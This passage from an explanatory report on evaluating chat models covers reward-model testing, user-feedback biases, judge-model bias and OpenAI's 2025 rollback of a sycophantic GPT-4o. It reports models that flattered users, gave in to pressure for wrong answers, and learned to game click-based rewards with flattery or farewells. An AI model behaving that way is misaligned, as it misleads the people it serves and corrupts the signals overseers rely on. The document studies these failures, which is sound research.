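
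### Which labels could show that training helped?

In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair, and the team compared reward models before and after training on those judgments. On test pairs where all three annotators agreed, the pointwise model's score rose from 66.8% to about 71%. When the test instead used one randomly chosen annotator's label per pair, its score barely changed, from 59.0% before training to between 58.9% and 60.2% afterwards.

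Pairs that divide annotators make an improvement harder to detect because even a perfect model can't predict which annotator's label the test will use. If the untrained model did no better than chance on those pairs, its scores on unanimous pairs and on the mixed test imply that annotators agreed unanimously on about 54% of the pairs. A four-point gain on unanimous pairs would then be about two points on the mixed test, which could easily disappear in a small sample. The pairwise model gained 1.5 to 2.4 points on the mixed test, compared with 5 to 6 points on unanimous pairs.

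Unlike the test data, the training data did not need unanimous labels. Pointwise models trained on one random label per pair scored 71.0% on the unanimous test, and those trained only on unanimous pairs scored 70.9%. For a developer with a fixed budget, it seems better to buy one label per pair for a large training set and three per pair for a smaller test set. The unanimous test leaves out every pair on which people's tastes differ, so it doesn't measure how models perform on those pairs. The team also warns that its experiment concerned engagement and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

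### Why recent prompts worked better

Meta also A/B tested the prompts it used in reinforcement learning. It trained two models from the same starting point, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The first model had 10.6% higher depth and 1.6% higher breadth. The team gives no confidence intervals for this test, but the effect on depth is large compared with the margins in its other tests.

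Both models learned from replies they had just written, so only the prompts were out of date. But in a chat, the prompt includes the earlier replies, which in an old conversation came from a previous model. The new model tends to copy their style.

The team saw signs of this copying with emojis. It removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so adding one could not directly earn a higher reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team concludes that the chat model learned to use emojis from earlier turns in the conversation. Alternatively, the reward model may have given higher scores to cheerful wording, which tends to come with emojis.

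Meta wanted to train on difficult prompts and first tried those with the lowest average reward scores, but this selected four times too many role-play and romantic conversations. Reward scores are comparable only between replies to the same prompt, so Meta switched to the prompts whose replies varied most in score.

In another A/B test, Meta compared two ways of using the reward. Online direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, uses the scores of all the replies generated for a prompt. GRPO produced 1.5% more breadth than online DPO.

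### Why Meta kept user signals out of the reward

Meta trained classifiers to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, send a heart or write feedback. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and thumbs-up ranked model versions in much the same order as the preference reward model did. But the team decided against using any of the classifiers as a direct reward because it had found four biases in the signals.

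Users often save their thumbs-up for the final answer rather than give it to a clarifying question, so a model rewarded for thumbs-ups would learn to write a long answer when it should have asked a question. Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when people say thank you and good night, so rewarding clicks also rewards flattery and farewells, as in Meta's Love-reaction study.

The other two biases come from the conversation around the reply. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier can predict reactions fairly well from the activity alone. The classifiers also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

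These last two biases should matter less when a developer compares replies to the same prompt, because the activity and the earlier turns are the same for every reply. They mostly make the classifier look more accurate than it is. The biases towards long answers and farewells are more dangerous in training, because the model can write either in reply to any prompt.

Evidence from other chatbots suggests that the biases depend on the signal. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined written feedback in two public collections of chat logs. Later messages often contained complaints and rarely praise, so a model trained on written feedback would learn something very different about how conversations end from one trained on thumbs-ups. In one collection, feedback was also more common later in the conversation.

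Meta's team also gives V12's failure as a reason for its decision, but doesn't make clear whether V12's reward included these signals. If it did, their biases might explain the failure better than the 70.7% win rate does. Meta ended up using the classifiers for continuing and thumbs-up only as extra scores when choosing which generated replies the next model should imitate. A biased score used this way can only favour some of the replies that existing models have already written, whereas in reinforcement learning the model would keep finding new ways to raise the score.

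## What happens when users like a model that experts doubt?

Unlike Meta, OpenAI included its users' clicks in the reward, and in April 2025 it released a version of GPT-4o that users had liked in a live test but some of its own expert testers had doubted. OpenAI withdrew the model within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it shouldn't have.

### From live test to rollback

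According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers had built many candidates and put a handful into live tests. Users preferred the answers of one that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

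Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a model with good metrics because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to release the model. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about its absurd flattery. When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

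Users favored the model in the A/B test, but users also exposed its problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who complained as OpenAI's most vocal users, so their anger doesn't prove that the test was wrong about the average user. The test may have correctly shown that most people enjoyed the model and still have been a bad reason to release it.

### A training fault and a release fault

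OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As a made-up example, suppose a flattering answer scores 10 points lower than a plain one on the primary reward. If the thumbs-up reward adds 6 points to the flattering answer, it still scores lower overall, and testing that change alone would reveal no problem. If another change in the same update adds another 6, the flattering answer scores 2 points higher than the plain one, and training will produce more flattery.

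Training may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour.

OpenAI's offline evaluations failed as badly as the live test, because none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already listed sycophancy as something to avoid. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Testing for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022. In *is chatgpt actually fixed now*, the former lead of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities also concludes that the company had not run the right tests. The episode is therefore better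 evidence that both methods miss faults nobody has decided to measure than that offline evaluation is safer than live feedback.

Accounts differ on how much the experts knew. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about the model's tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. OpenAI mostly needed better tests if the testers had only a vague feeling that something was wrong, but it needed to give them more power to stop a release if they had named the problem.

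Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals, almost all of them good, and researchers are used to trusting measurements over gut feelings. He also points out that slightly strange models are common and that it is hard to say what is wrong with them. A company that blocked every release someone found slightly odd might release very little.

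### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

The most important promise was that OpenAI would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and would do so on the strength of qualitative concerns even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process;
- give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing;
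- sometimes run an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before launch;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise about qualitative concerns leaves a lot unspecified, such as how many testers have to object and whether they have to say what is wrong.

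The rollback fixed less than it seemed to. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because an earlier version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. If the current model already has a fault, a release gate that only compares candidates with that model can pass one that is just as bad.

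GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025 and was less validating. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 Hungarian-language article from PCWPlus, reports that the share of sycophantic answers in OpenAI's targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of live use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI has also added the simulated-deployment check described earlier. These changes improve measurement, but they don't settle whether a tester's unease about something unmeasured would now stop a launch.

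### Agreement is pleasant

A thumbs-up records how a person feels about an answer just after reading it, and people tend to like being agreed with. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with three versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. In a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the default with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7%. The default's result suggests that, a year after the GPT-4o episode, at least one of OpenAI's smaller models still gave in easily to pressure from users.

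Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions, assigned at random. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version lower than the default, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Both sycophantic versions got about the same ratings as the default. More agreement may stop raising ratings past some point, or the default may already have been agreeable enough.

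These results don't show that people prefer false answers, because the policy questions had no correct answer and the researchers measured accuracy on a different task. Their instructions also changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked its bluntness more than its disagreement. The difference matters to developers, who can make a model more tactful without making it less accurate.

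Lambert quotes a related suggestion from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Unlike a stranger, the person who thought of the soggy cereal cafe has a stake in hearing that it is a good idea. InstructGPT's labellers judged answers to other people's prompts, which probably made them harder to flatter.

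### Faults that ordinary readers miss

Users may also fail to notice that an answer has a problem. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied this in emotional support. They gave GPT-5.6 about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, and had it answer each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. They measured three behaviours in the answers: soothing (comforting the person), reframing (offering another way of seeing the situation) and endorsing (treating the person's own view of the situation as fact). An example of endorsing is "They clearly don't respect you", said of someone the model knows only from the post.

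The friend and the therapist were both more soothing than the default, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. The differences from the default were modest, about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

To find out who notices, Chi and colleagues had two clinically trained annotators from a university counselling programme code 60 of the answers. They also had 94 adults without that training rate 90 answers, with about three people rating each. Of the 30 instances of endorsing that both annotators had marked, a majority of the lay raters spotted 18, or 60% (95% interval 42% to 75%). For soothing, the figure was 86%. The lay raters found the friend (2.87 out of 4) and the therapist (2.78) about equally helpful, and a prespecified test ruled out a gap of more than half a point.

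Here users were close to indifferent between the two personas, whereas with GPT-4o they actively preferred the sycophantic model. A live test of the personas might well end in a tie, and the developer could then choose between them on price or engagement without knowing that one was more likely to tell upset people they were right.

The study's evidence that experts are superior is weaker than its title suggests. The two annotators agreed only moderately about endorsing (0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64), compared with 0.80 for soothing. The average lay rating matched the average expert rating about as well, at 0.41, although averaging several people's scores inflates that figure. The 60% also rests on only 30 instances, and the lay raters were reading about other people's troubles. The researchers did not measure whether endorsing harmed anyone,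 and they accept that it can be appropriate, for instance when someone has been treated unfairly.

### A writing tool that helped more and pleased less

Sometimes people can't judge help immediately because its benefit comes later. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) tested this at Microsoft Research in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. Each of the 297 participants wrote two professional briefs with help from GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about introducing hybrid work at a large client.

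For the first brief, the researchers randomly gave 153 people an interface that made them plan before the AI wrote anything. After the writer typed a request, a panel appeared with questions about the message, the intended reader and the result the writer wanted. A second panel then gave options for the analysis, the structure and the points to cover. The other 144 people had the same chat window and document editor without the panels. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

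| | Planning panels | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Mental workload, first brief (1–10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Time on second brief, no panels for anyone | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Quality of prompts, second brief (0–39) | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Recalled first topic three days later | 65% | 46% |
| Recalled second topic three days later | 54% | 38% |

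A judge model scored the briefs from 1 to 4 on seven criteria. First briefs written with the panels scored 0.089 points higher than the other group's (95% interval 0.023 to 0.155), and the same people's second briefs scored 0.070 higher (0.004 to 0.136). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random first brief from the panel group would beat one from the other group about 58% of the time, and a second brief about 56%. But people who had used the panels rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. A developer who chose between the two interfaces by user ratings would have picked the one that produced lower-scoring briefs.

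The size of the benefit is uncertain. Human raters scored 107 of the briefs and found much larger advantages, of 0.44 and 0.43 points. However, they saw the original formatting, which included more headings in the panel group's briefs, while the judge model was given plain text. The recall results come from the 159 people who answered the follow-up survey, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it named the topic of either brief. Participants wrote the second brief straight after the first, so the experiment can't show whether the better habits lasted. The experiment also changed the interface, not the model, though a model that asks clarifying questions before it starts would probably face the same problem.

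The low ratings were also understandable. The panels took people an extra 11 minutes and, by the judge model's scores, brought only a small improvement, so someone with a deadline could reasonably prefer the faster tool. But people gave their ratings immediately after the first brief, when they knew how much time the panels had taken and could only guess how much they had helped. They had not yet written the second brief, and nobody had told them how their work compared with that of people who had no panels.

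Help that feels useful can also leave people less able to manage alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people could ask an AI for help during the middle phase. In a final phase without AI, those who had asked for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, and they overestimated how well they had done. People chose whether to ask for help, so those who did may already have been worse at puzzles.

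### The case for trusting users

Even when experts know better, there are good reasons not to ignore users. Users know best what they are trying to do and what they enjoy. They may want comfort rather than advice, or a quick draft rather than a good one, and an expert who marks down an answer for giving them that replaces the user's goal with a different one. Users also know facts about their own lives that an expert reading a single post does not. For example, an annotator who marks "They clearly don't respect you" as unjustified agreement has never met the person in question.

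Experts may be unrepresentative too. The model designers who did OpenAI's "vibe checks" knew the Model Spec well. Their expertise was in what the company wanted, not in mental health or in what most users need. Lambert adds that people at leading labs often use carefully written prompts or special versions of a model, so their experience differs from the average user's. Meta objects that annotators learn the researchers' idea of what people want, and this objection seems to apply even more strongly to a company's own designers.

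Lambert also asks whether the withdrawn GPT-4o might have been a far better assistant for most conversations and bad only for personal reflection and debate. Nothing OpenAI published rules this out. If so, the experts and the users were each right about different uses of the model, and the mistake was to give everyone one default. OpenAI similarly wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that no single default could suit the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, and it promised a choice of personalities.

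Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. By the end of November 2025 OpenAI was letting customers choose personalities such as "candid" or "friendly". Besides respecting users' wishes, the company wanted more people to use ChatGPT every day. In October the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and had linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

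A majority of users also can't decide whether a model is safe for other people, because their authority covers only their own tastes. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a live test of a new model on 100,000 people, that would be about 70 of them. Even if the model made all 70 worse, the average rating would hardly change, and some of them might click thumbs-up.

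### Who is better placed to judge what

The sensible question is which group can actually observe the quality that the developer cares about.

| Quality | Better judge | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, length and format | User | A pleasant style can make a weak answer seem better |
| Whether the answer addressed what the user meant | User | Few users report a misunderstanding |
| Whether the help was worth the effort | User, once the results are known | An immediate rating counts the effort but not later benefits |
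| Accuracy and professional standards | Domain expert | Experts overlook errors and sometimes disagree |
| Unjustified agreement with the user | Trained rater | The rater may not know the facts, and even experts agree only moderately |
| Effects on well-being or skill | Neither, from one answer | The developer has to follow people over time |

Asking users again later would still leave the judgment to them but rely less on first impressions. OpenAI said in its first statement that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Return visits are a poor substitute for that, since HH did well on them, so OpenAI would have to ask people or check how things turned out for them.

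Letting people choose a personality works for the qualities in the first row of the table. It is less safe when a choice of tone also changes something that users can't easily see. In Chi and colleagues' experiment, telling the model to act as a close friend made it warmer and also more willing to endorse one side of a story. Someone who picks "friendly" from a menu probably isn't asking for that endorsement. The developer would need trained raters to test each personality separately.

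## Can automated scores replace expert judges?

Judge models are much faster than trained raters. Jha ran several on 2,500 pairs of chat answers, in both orders, and each model took between 49 and 122 minutes on a single workstation. A person spending five minutes on each pair would need about 210 hours. If automated scores were as good as expert verdicts, a developer could test every candidate model on thousands of prompts and score every output during training. How close they come depends on whether a programmed check, a judge model or a reward model produces them.

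### What a programmed check can settle

A programmed check is decisive when the code tests exactly what the developer wants to know. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a mathematician can rely on the theorem without reading the proof. Software tests are weaker evidence because a program that passes 50 tests may still fail on an input they don't cover.

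Where code can check an answer, other automated scores are poor substitutes. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models and judge models could pick the one answer out of four that obeyed an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u". The best of the leading models picked it 66.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, while a line of code would get it right every time. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of programs in which one passed its tests and the other failed. The best reward model chose the working program 74% of the time, two did no better than guessing, and a baseline that preferred longer answers was right only 31% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but a developer who can run the program doesn't need a model to judge whether it works.

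An answer can pass an automated check and still be bad. For example, a model told to avoid the letter u could comply by writing nonsense, so Malik and colleagues checked that obeying the instruction hadn't spoiled the answer in other ways. They also went through every maths item by hand, because programs that extract a final answer from a model's working are unreliable and might reject "one half" when the reference answer is 0.5. Multiple-choice tests can instead reward bad reasoning, since a model can write a page of nonsense and then pick the right letter by chance.

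Frick and colleagues assumed that experts would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help to choose between two correct answers. A reward model's accuracy at picking correct answers predicted which trained models people would vote for less well than its accuracy at picking the answers people preferred. Style explained a little of the difference, because when the votes were adjusted for style, the preference measures predicted them slightly less well and the correctness measures did just as well as before. A programmed check is therefore a good release gate for the property it tests, but a poor estimate of overall quality.

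### GDPval's automated grader

Most professional work has no such check, so OpenAI built a judge model for GDPval. The judge runs on GPT-5 and, like the human experts, compares the model's file with the professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues used the same measure for the judge's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other, giving half credit when only one of the two called a tie. Agreement averaged 65.7% between the judge and the experts, and 70.8% between experts.

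The grader agreed with experts five points less often than experts agreed with each other. Guessing would produce at least 50% agreement. The grader was 15.7 points above that level and the experts were 20.8 points above it, so the grader achieved about three-quarters of the agreement above 50% that a second expert would. Even that fraction may be too high, because experts preferred the professional's file in most comparisons, and a grader that always chose the professional's file would agree with them more than half the time without opening either one. The averages also leave out 12 of the 220 public tasks that the grader could not assess reliably, for example because it had no internet access or could run only Python code.

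A developer comparing two models cares more about the overall win rate than about individual verdicts. Random errors by the judge only pull the win rate towards 50%, as careless clicks by users do. The developer can make up for this with extra comparisons, which are easy to collect when no person has to read them. But extra comparisons can't correct an error that always favours the same model.

GDPval's grader may make errors of this kind. It agreed less with experts about the outputs of capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. Experts also agreed less with one another about strong models, because their files are harder to tell from a professional's, but this can't fully explain the grader's lower agreement, since it came closer to the experts' level of agreement on other companies' models. OpenAI could still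 use the grader to compare two versions of its own models if it favoured both equally, but that is risky to assume when one is more closely related to the grader.

The bias could also affect a result twice. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 choose the best of four submissions. If a GPT-5 grader then scored that submission, it would reward whatever quirks had led GPT-5 to choose it. The researchers recommend expert comparison and do not consider the grader a full substitute for it.

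### Do judge models side with experts or with the crowd?

Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers. Jha had three open-weight models judge pairs from MultiPref, then compared their verdicts with the majority label from each pool of annotators.

| Judge model | Agreed with experts | Agreed with crowd | Difference in points (95% interval) | Reversed when answers swapped places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
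| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | −6.9 (−10.3 to −3.4) | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | −5.2 (−8.2 to −2.2) | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | −3.7 (−6.7 to −0.8) | 23.7% |

The agreement figures cover only the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders. Jha's main measure, chosen in advance, used all the pairs and showed smaller differences of 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, with two of the three intervals reaching zero. All three models still agreed more with the crowd, so the effect is probably real but small.

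Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* that judges were much closer to experts. They had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score the 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles in SummEval, a collection from 2021. Three experts with a background in summarisation research and five crowd workers had already scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Haldar and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and negative numbers mean systematic disagreement.

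| Quality | Gemma 3 and experts | Qwen 3.5 and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Consistency | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.35 |
| Fluency | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.39 |
| Relevance | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.06 |

On every quality except fluency, both judges agreed more with the experts than with the crowd, by between 0.41 and 0.97.

Differences between the judge models are unlikely to explain the contrast, because both studies used Qwen and Gemma models, mostly with about 27 billion parameters and at most one generation apart.

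The crowd workers' scores are a larger part of why judge models were closer to SummEval's experts than to its crowd. The crowd workers barely distinguished between the four qualities, and their most common score for each was 4. Their scores matched the experts' no better than chance, so a judge model could be closer to the experts than to the crowd without being much like an expert. MultiPref's experts and crowd workers agreed with each other more.

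SummEval's expert scores were also unusually careful. After a second round in which the experts corrected their ratings, their agreement with one another rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Careful labels are easier for an automated judge to match. A judge that is right 75% of the time will agree with 70% of labels that are 90% accurate, but with only 60% of labels that are 70% accurate, even if the judge and both groups of labelers have the same preferences.

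This kind of noise can't easily explain why the judges leaned towards the crowd on MultiPref. The two experts there contradicted each other on half the pairs, but the crowd workers seem to have been no more consistent. By Jha's counts, the two crowd workers agreed on only about 55% of the pairs on which the two experts agreed. Jha had attributed the lean to noise in the labels but withdrew that explanation, because it predicted that steadier judges would lean further towards the crowd, and they leaned less. It is also possible that developers train open-weight models on the preferences of paid crowd workers and the models retain those preferences, but Jha could not test this.

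The tasks differ too. A judge can compare a summary with its article, and Haldar and colleagues gave their judges the same definitions of quality the experts used, plus a description of what each score meant. Much of the experts' skill in this task was applying those definitions, which fit in a prompt. MultiPref's annotators chose between chat answers on many subjects, where preferences often depend on something like the amount of detail, and it is hard to put what a doctor or lawyer would notice into a prompt.

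The experts' median score for fluency was 5 on 86% of the summaries. Gemma 3 gave the same score as the experts only 13% of the time and Qwen 3.5 only 25%, usually because they scored lower. One reason may be that the summaries were in lower case and the prompt listed capitalisation errors as a fault. Both judges still tended to give higher scores to the summaries that experts rated higher, with rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30. A judge that scores everything too low can still help to choose between two models, but it is much less useful for a release gate that requires an average score of 4.

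Relevance was the most promising case for replacing an expert with a judge model. On average, one expert's agreement with the median of the other two was 0.42, lower than either judge model's agreement with the median of all three. This comparison slightly favours the judge models, because a median of three scores is less noisy and so easier to match. It still suggests that a judge model can be about as good as an additional expert when experts disagree a lot.

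Anyone who claims that an automated judge "agrees with humans" needs to specify which humans. If the judge is meant to replace a panel of lawyers, the developer should measure its agreement with lawyers on legal tasks.

### Verdicts that change with the order

Jha's three judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when the answers swapped places, choosing the same position both times. Suppose two models are equally good, and a judge always picks the first answer on 24% of pairs and splits the rest evenly between the models. If the developer always shows the candidate's answer first, the candidate wins 24% + 38% = 62% of the comparisons. If the position bias affects 44.6% of pairs instead, the candidate wins 72%.

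The remedy is to show the judge every pair in both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie. Equal models then score 50% again. This doubles the number of judgments, and pairs with reversed verdicts don't help determine which model is better. But without the remedy, the bias could easily be larger than the improvement the developer wants to measure.

Stronger models have the same weakness. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), eight frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, compared versions of a chat answer that differed in where an advertisement appeared. On average, 31.4% of verdicts changed when the two versions were swapped, and the most consistent model still changed 24.4% of its verdicts. These rates include changes between a tie and a win, and the two versions were very similar, so models may be more consistent when one answer is clearly better.

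The same judges were also poor at predicting which version human annotators would choose. With three possible verdicts, the best was right 48.1% of the time when the advertisement had a "sponsored" label and 50.3% when it did not. Most judges strongly favoured putting the advertisement at the end, whereas people preferred an unlabelled one late in the answer but before the end. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, was the least accurate judge until Ai and colleagues trained it on human choices. It then reached 50.5% with the label and 55.8% without, beating each of the eight frontier models and their majority vote. The annotators were ordinary readers, so the experiment didn't measure how well the judges would match experts. But it suggests that a developer may gain more from human labels on its own task than from a stronger judge.

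A judge's output format can matter even more than the order. Jha had one judge give its verdicts both as a single character and inside a short piece of structured text, keeping the prompt and other settings the same. The verdicts matched on only 47.2% of 500 pairs. The change moved 146 verdicts from answer A to answer B and only three in the other direction. A developer who changes the output format halfway through a project may therefore see a change in win rate unrelated to the models.

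An AI judge's stated score can also leave out useful information. Haldar and colleagues trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict expert scores from a judge's internal activations. They trained the probes on 1,280 summaries and tested them on 320 others. In seven of eight cases, the probes' scores agreed with the experts' scores better than the judge's own did. On fluency, Gemma 3's agreement with experts rose from −0.42 to 0.56. Much of that gain came from learning how the experts used the scale, because a correction based only on the probabilities the judge gave to each score reached 0.38. The rest came from information in the activations that the score had not captured. The method requires access to the model's internals and expert labels, so it can extend experts' judgments to more summaries but cannot replace the experts.

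### Does a more accurate reward model train a better model?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. But they want to know how good a model trained on its scores will be, and the only direct way to find out is to train one.

Frick and colleagues did this with nine reward models in 2024. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired its highest-scoring answer to every prompt with one of the other answers, chosen at random. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each set of pairs and entered the nine copies in Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were comparing.

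The resulting models scored between 1,172 and 1,216 on the Arena's Elo-style scale, while the original Llama scored 1,178. By the usual Elo formula, the best would beat the worst only about 56% of the time. Four of the nine reward models each produced a model that scored slightly below the original, though the differences were within the margin of error.

A reward model's accuracy on human preferences was the best single predictor of these scores, with a correlation of 0.77. With only nine models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many predictors, so the best one probably looked better than it was. Two of their other findings are still useful. A reward model's ability to rank whole language models correctly had almost no correlation with the quality of the model it trained, probably because errors cancel in a ranking, as they did for MultiPref.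 Scores on the original RewardBench, then the standard test, correlated negatively with the votes.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a reward model as the true standard to avoid the cost of human votes. They trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the standard and the other nine as imperfect copies. They then optimised a language model towards each copy and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved.

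They used best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, leaving the language model unchanged. They also used PPO, a reinforcement learning method that updates the language model to earn higher scores. The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and the final result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Copies with similar accuracy could produce quite different results, partly because some led to much more over-optimisation than others.

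With a correlation of 0.61, accuracy helps a developer choose a reward model, but the most accurate one is often not the best choice. Wen and colleagues took the most accurate copy each time and recorded where the model trained against it with PPO ranked, counting first place as 1, second as 1/2, third as 1/3 and so on. The average was 0.52. Choosing at random among the nine would give 0.31, and always choosing the best would give 1.

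This experiment differs from ordinary practice in two ways that could affect the result. Randomly flipped labels lack the consistent biases of real annotators, such as a liking for long answers, so real reward models may be less predictable. But the researchers also ran PPO without the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model, which probably made over-optimisation worse.

Malik and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in June 2025. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts covering areas such as factual accuracy, maths and safety, and for most of them the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. The researchers also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on seven other tests. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and the results on those tests was 0.87.

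Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train one language model with PPO. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Every decent reward model whose background matched the language model's raised that average to about 60, even though the reward models' own benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Very weak reward models gave worse results. Training directly on the preference pairs with DPO gave 60.3. Raising a reward model's score from 50 to 68 might therefore gain a developer almost nothing. However, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide any later decline from over-optimisation. A better reward model may still allow a developer to train for longer before quality starts to fall.

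Results fell sharply when the reward model started from a different base model than the language model, or had learned from prompts unlike those used in PPO. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly improved the language model. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model and prompts instead of downloading the leaderboard's top model.

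None of these three studies used domain experts to judge the trained models. Frick and colleagues used votes from the public, Wen and colleagues used another reward model, and Malik and colleagues used standard benchmarks. The studies can show whether a reward model passes on the preferences or knowledge it was tested for, but not whether a model trained with it would satisfy a panel of lawyers.

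### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not on the size of the gap. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the gap matters too. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores across the outputs the language model is likely to write for a prompt.

Suppose a model is equally likely to write answer A or answer B, and A is better. If their scores differ by g, the reward variance is g²/4. A reward model that gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0 produces a variance of 0.25, while one that gives A 0.01 and B 0 produces a variance of 0.000025. Both are 100% accurate because they rank A above B.

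To see what this does to training, imagine that the model has one adjustable number for each answer. If d is the difference between the two numbers, the probability of writing A is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). A training step that follows the reward adds

2 × p(1 − p) × g × step size

to d. With p at 0.5 and a step size of 1, the reward model with the wide gap adds 0.5, which raises the probability of A to 62%. The one with the narrow gap adds 0.005, which raises it to 50.1%. It needs about 100 times as many steps to make the same progress.

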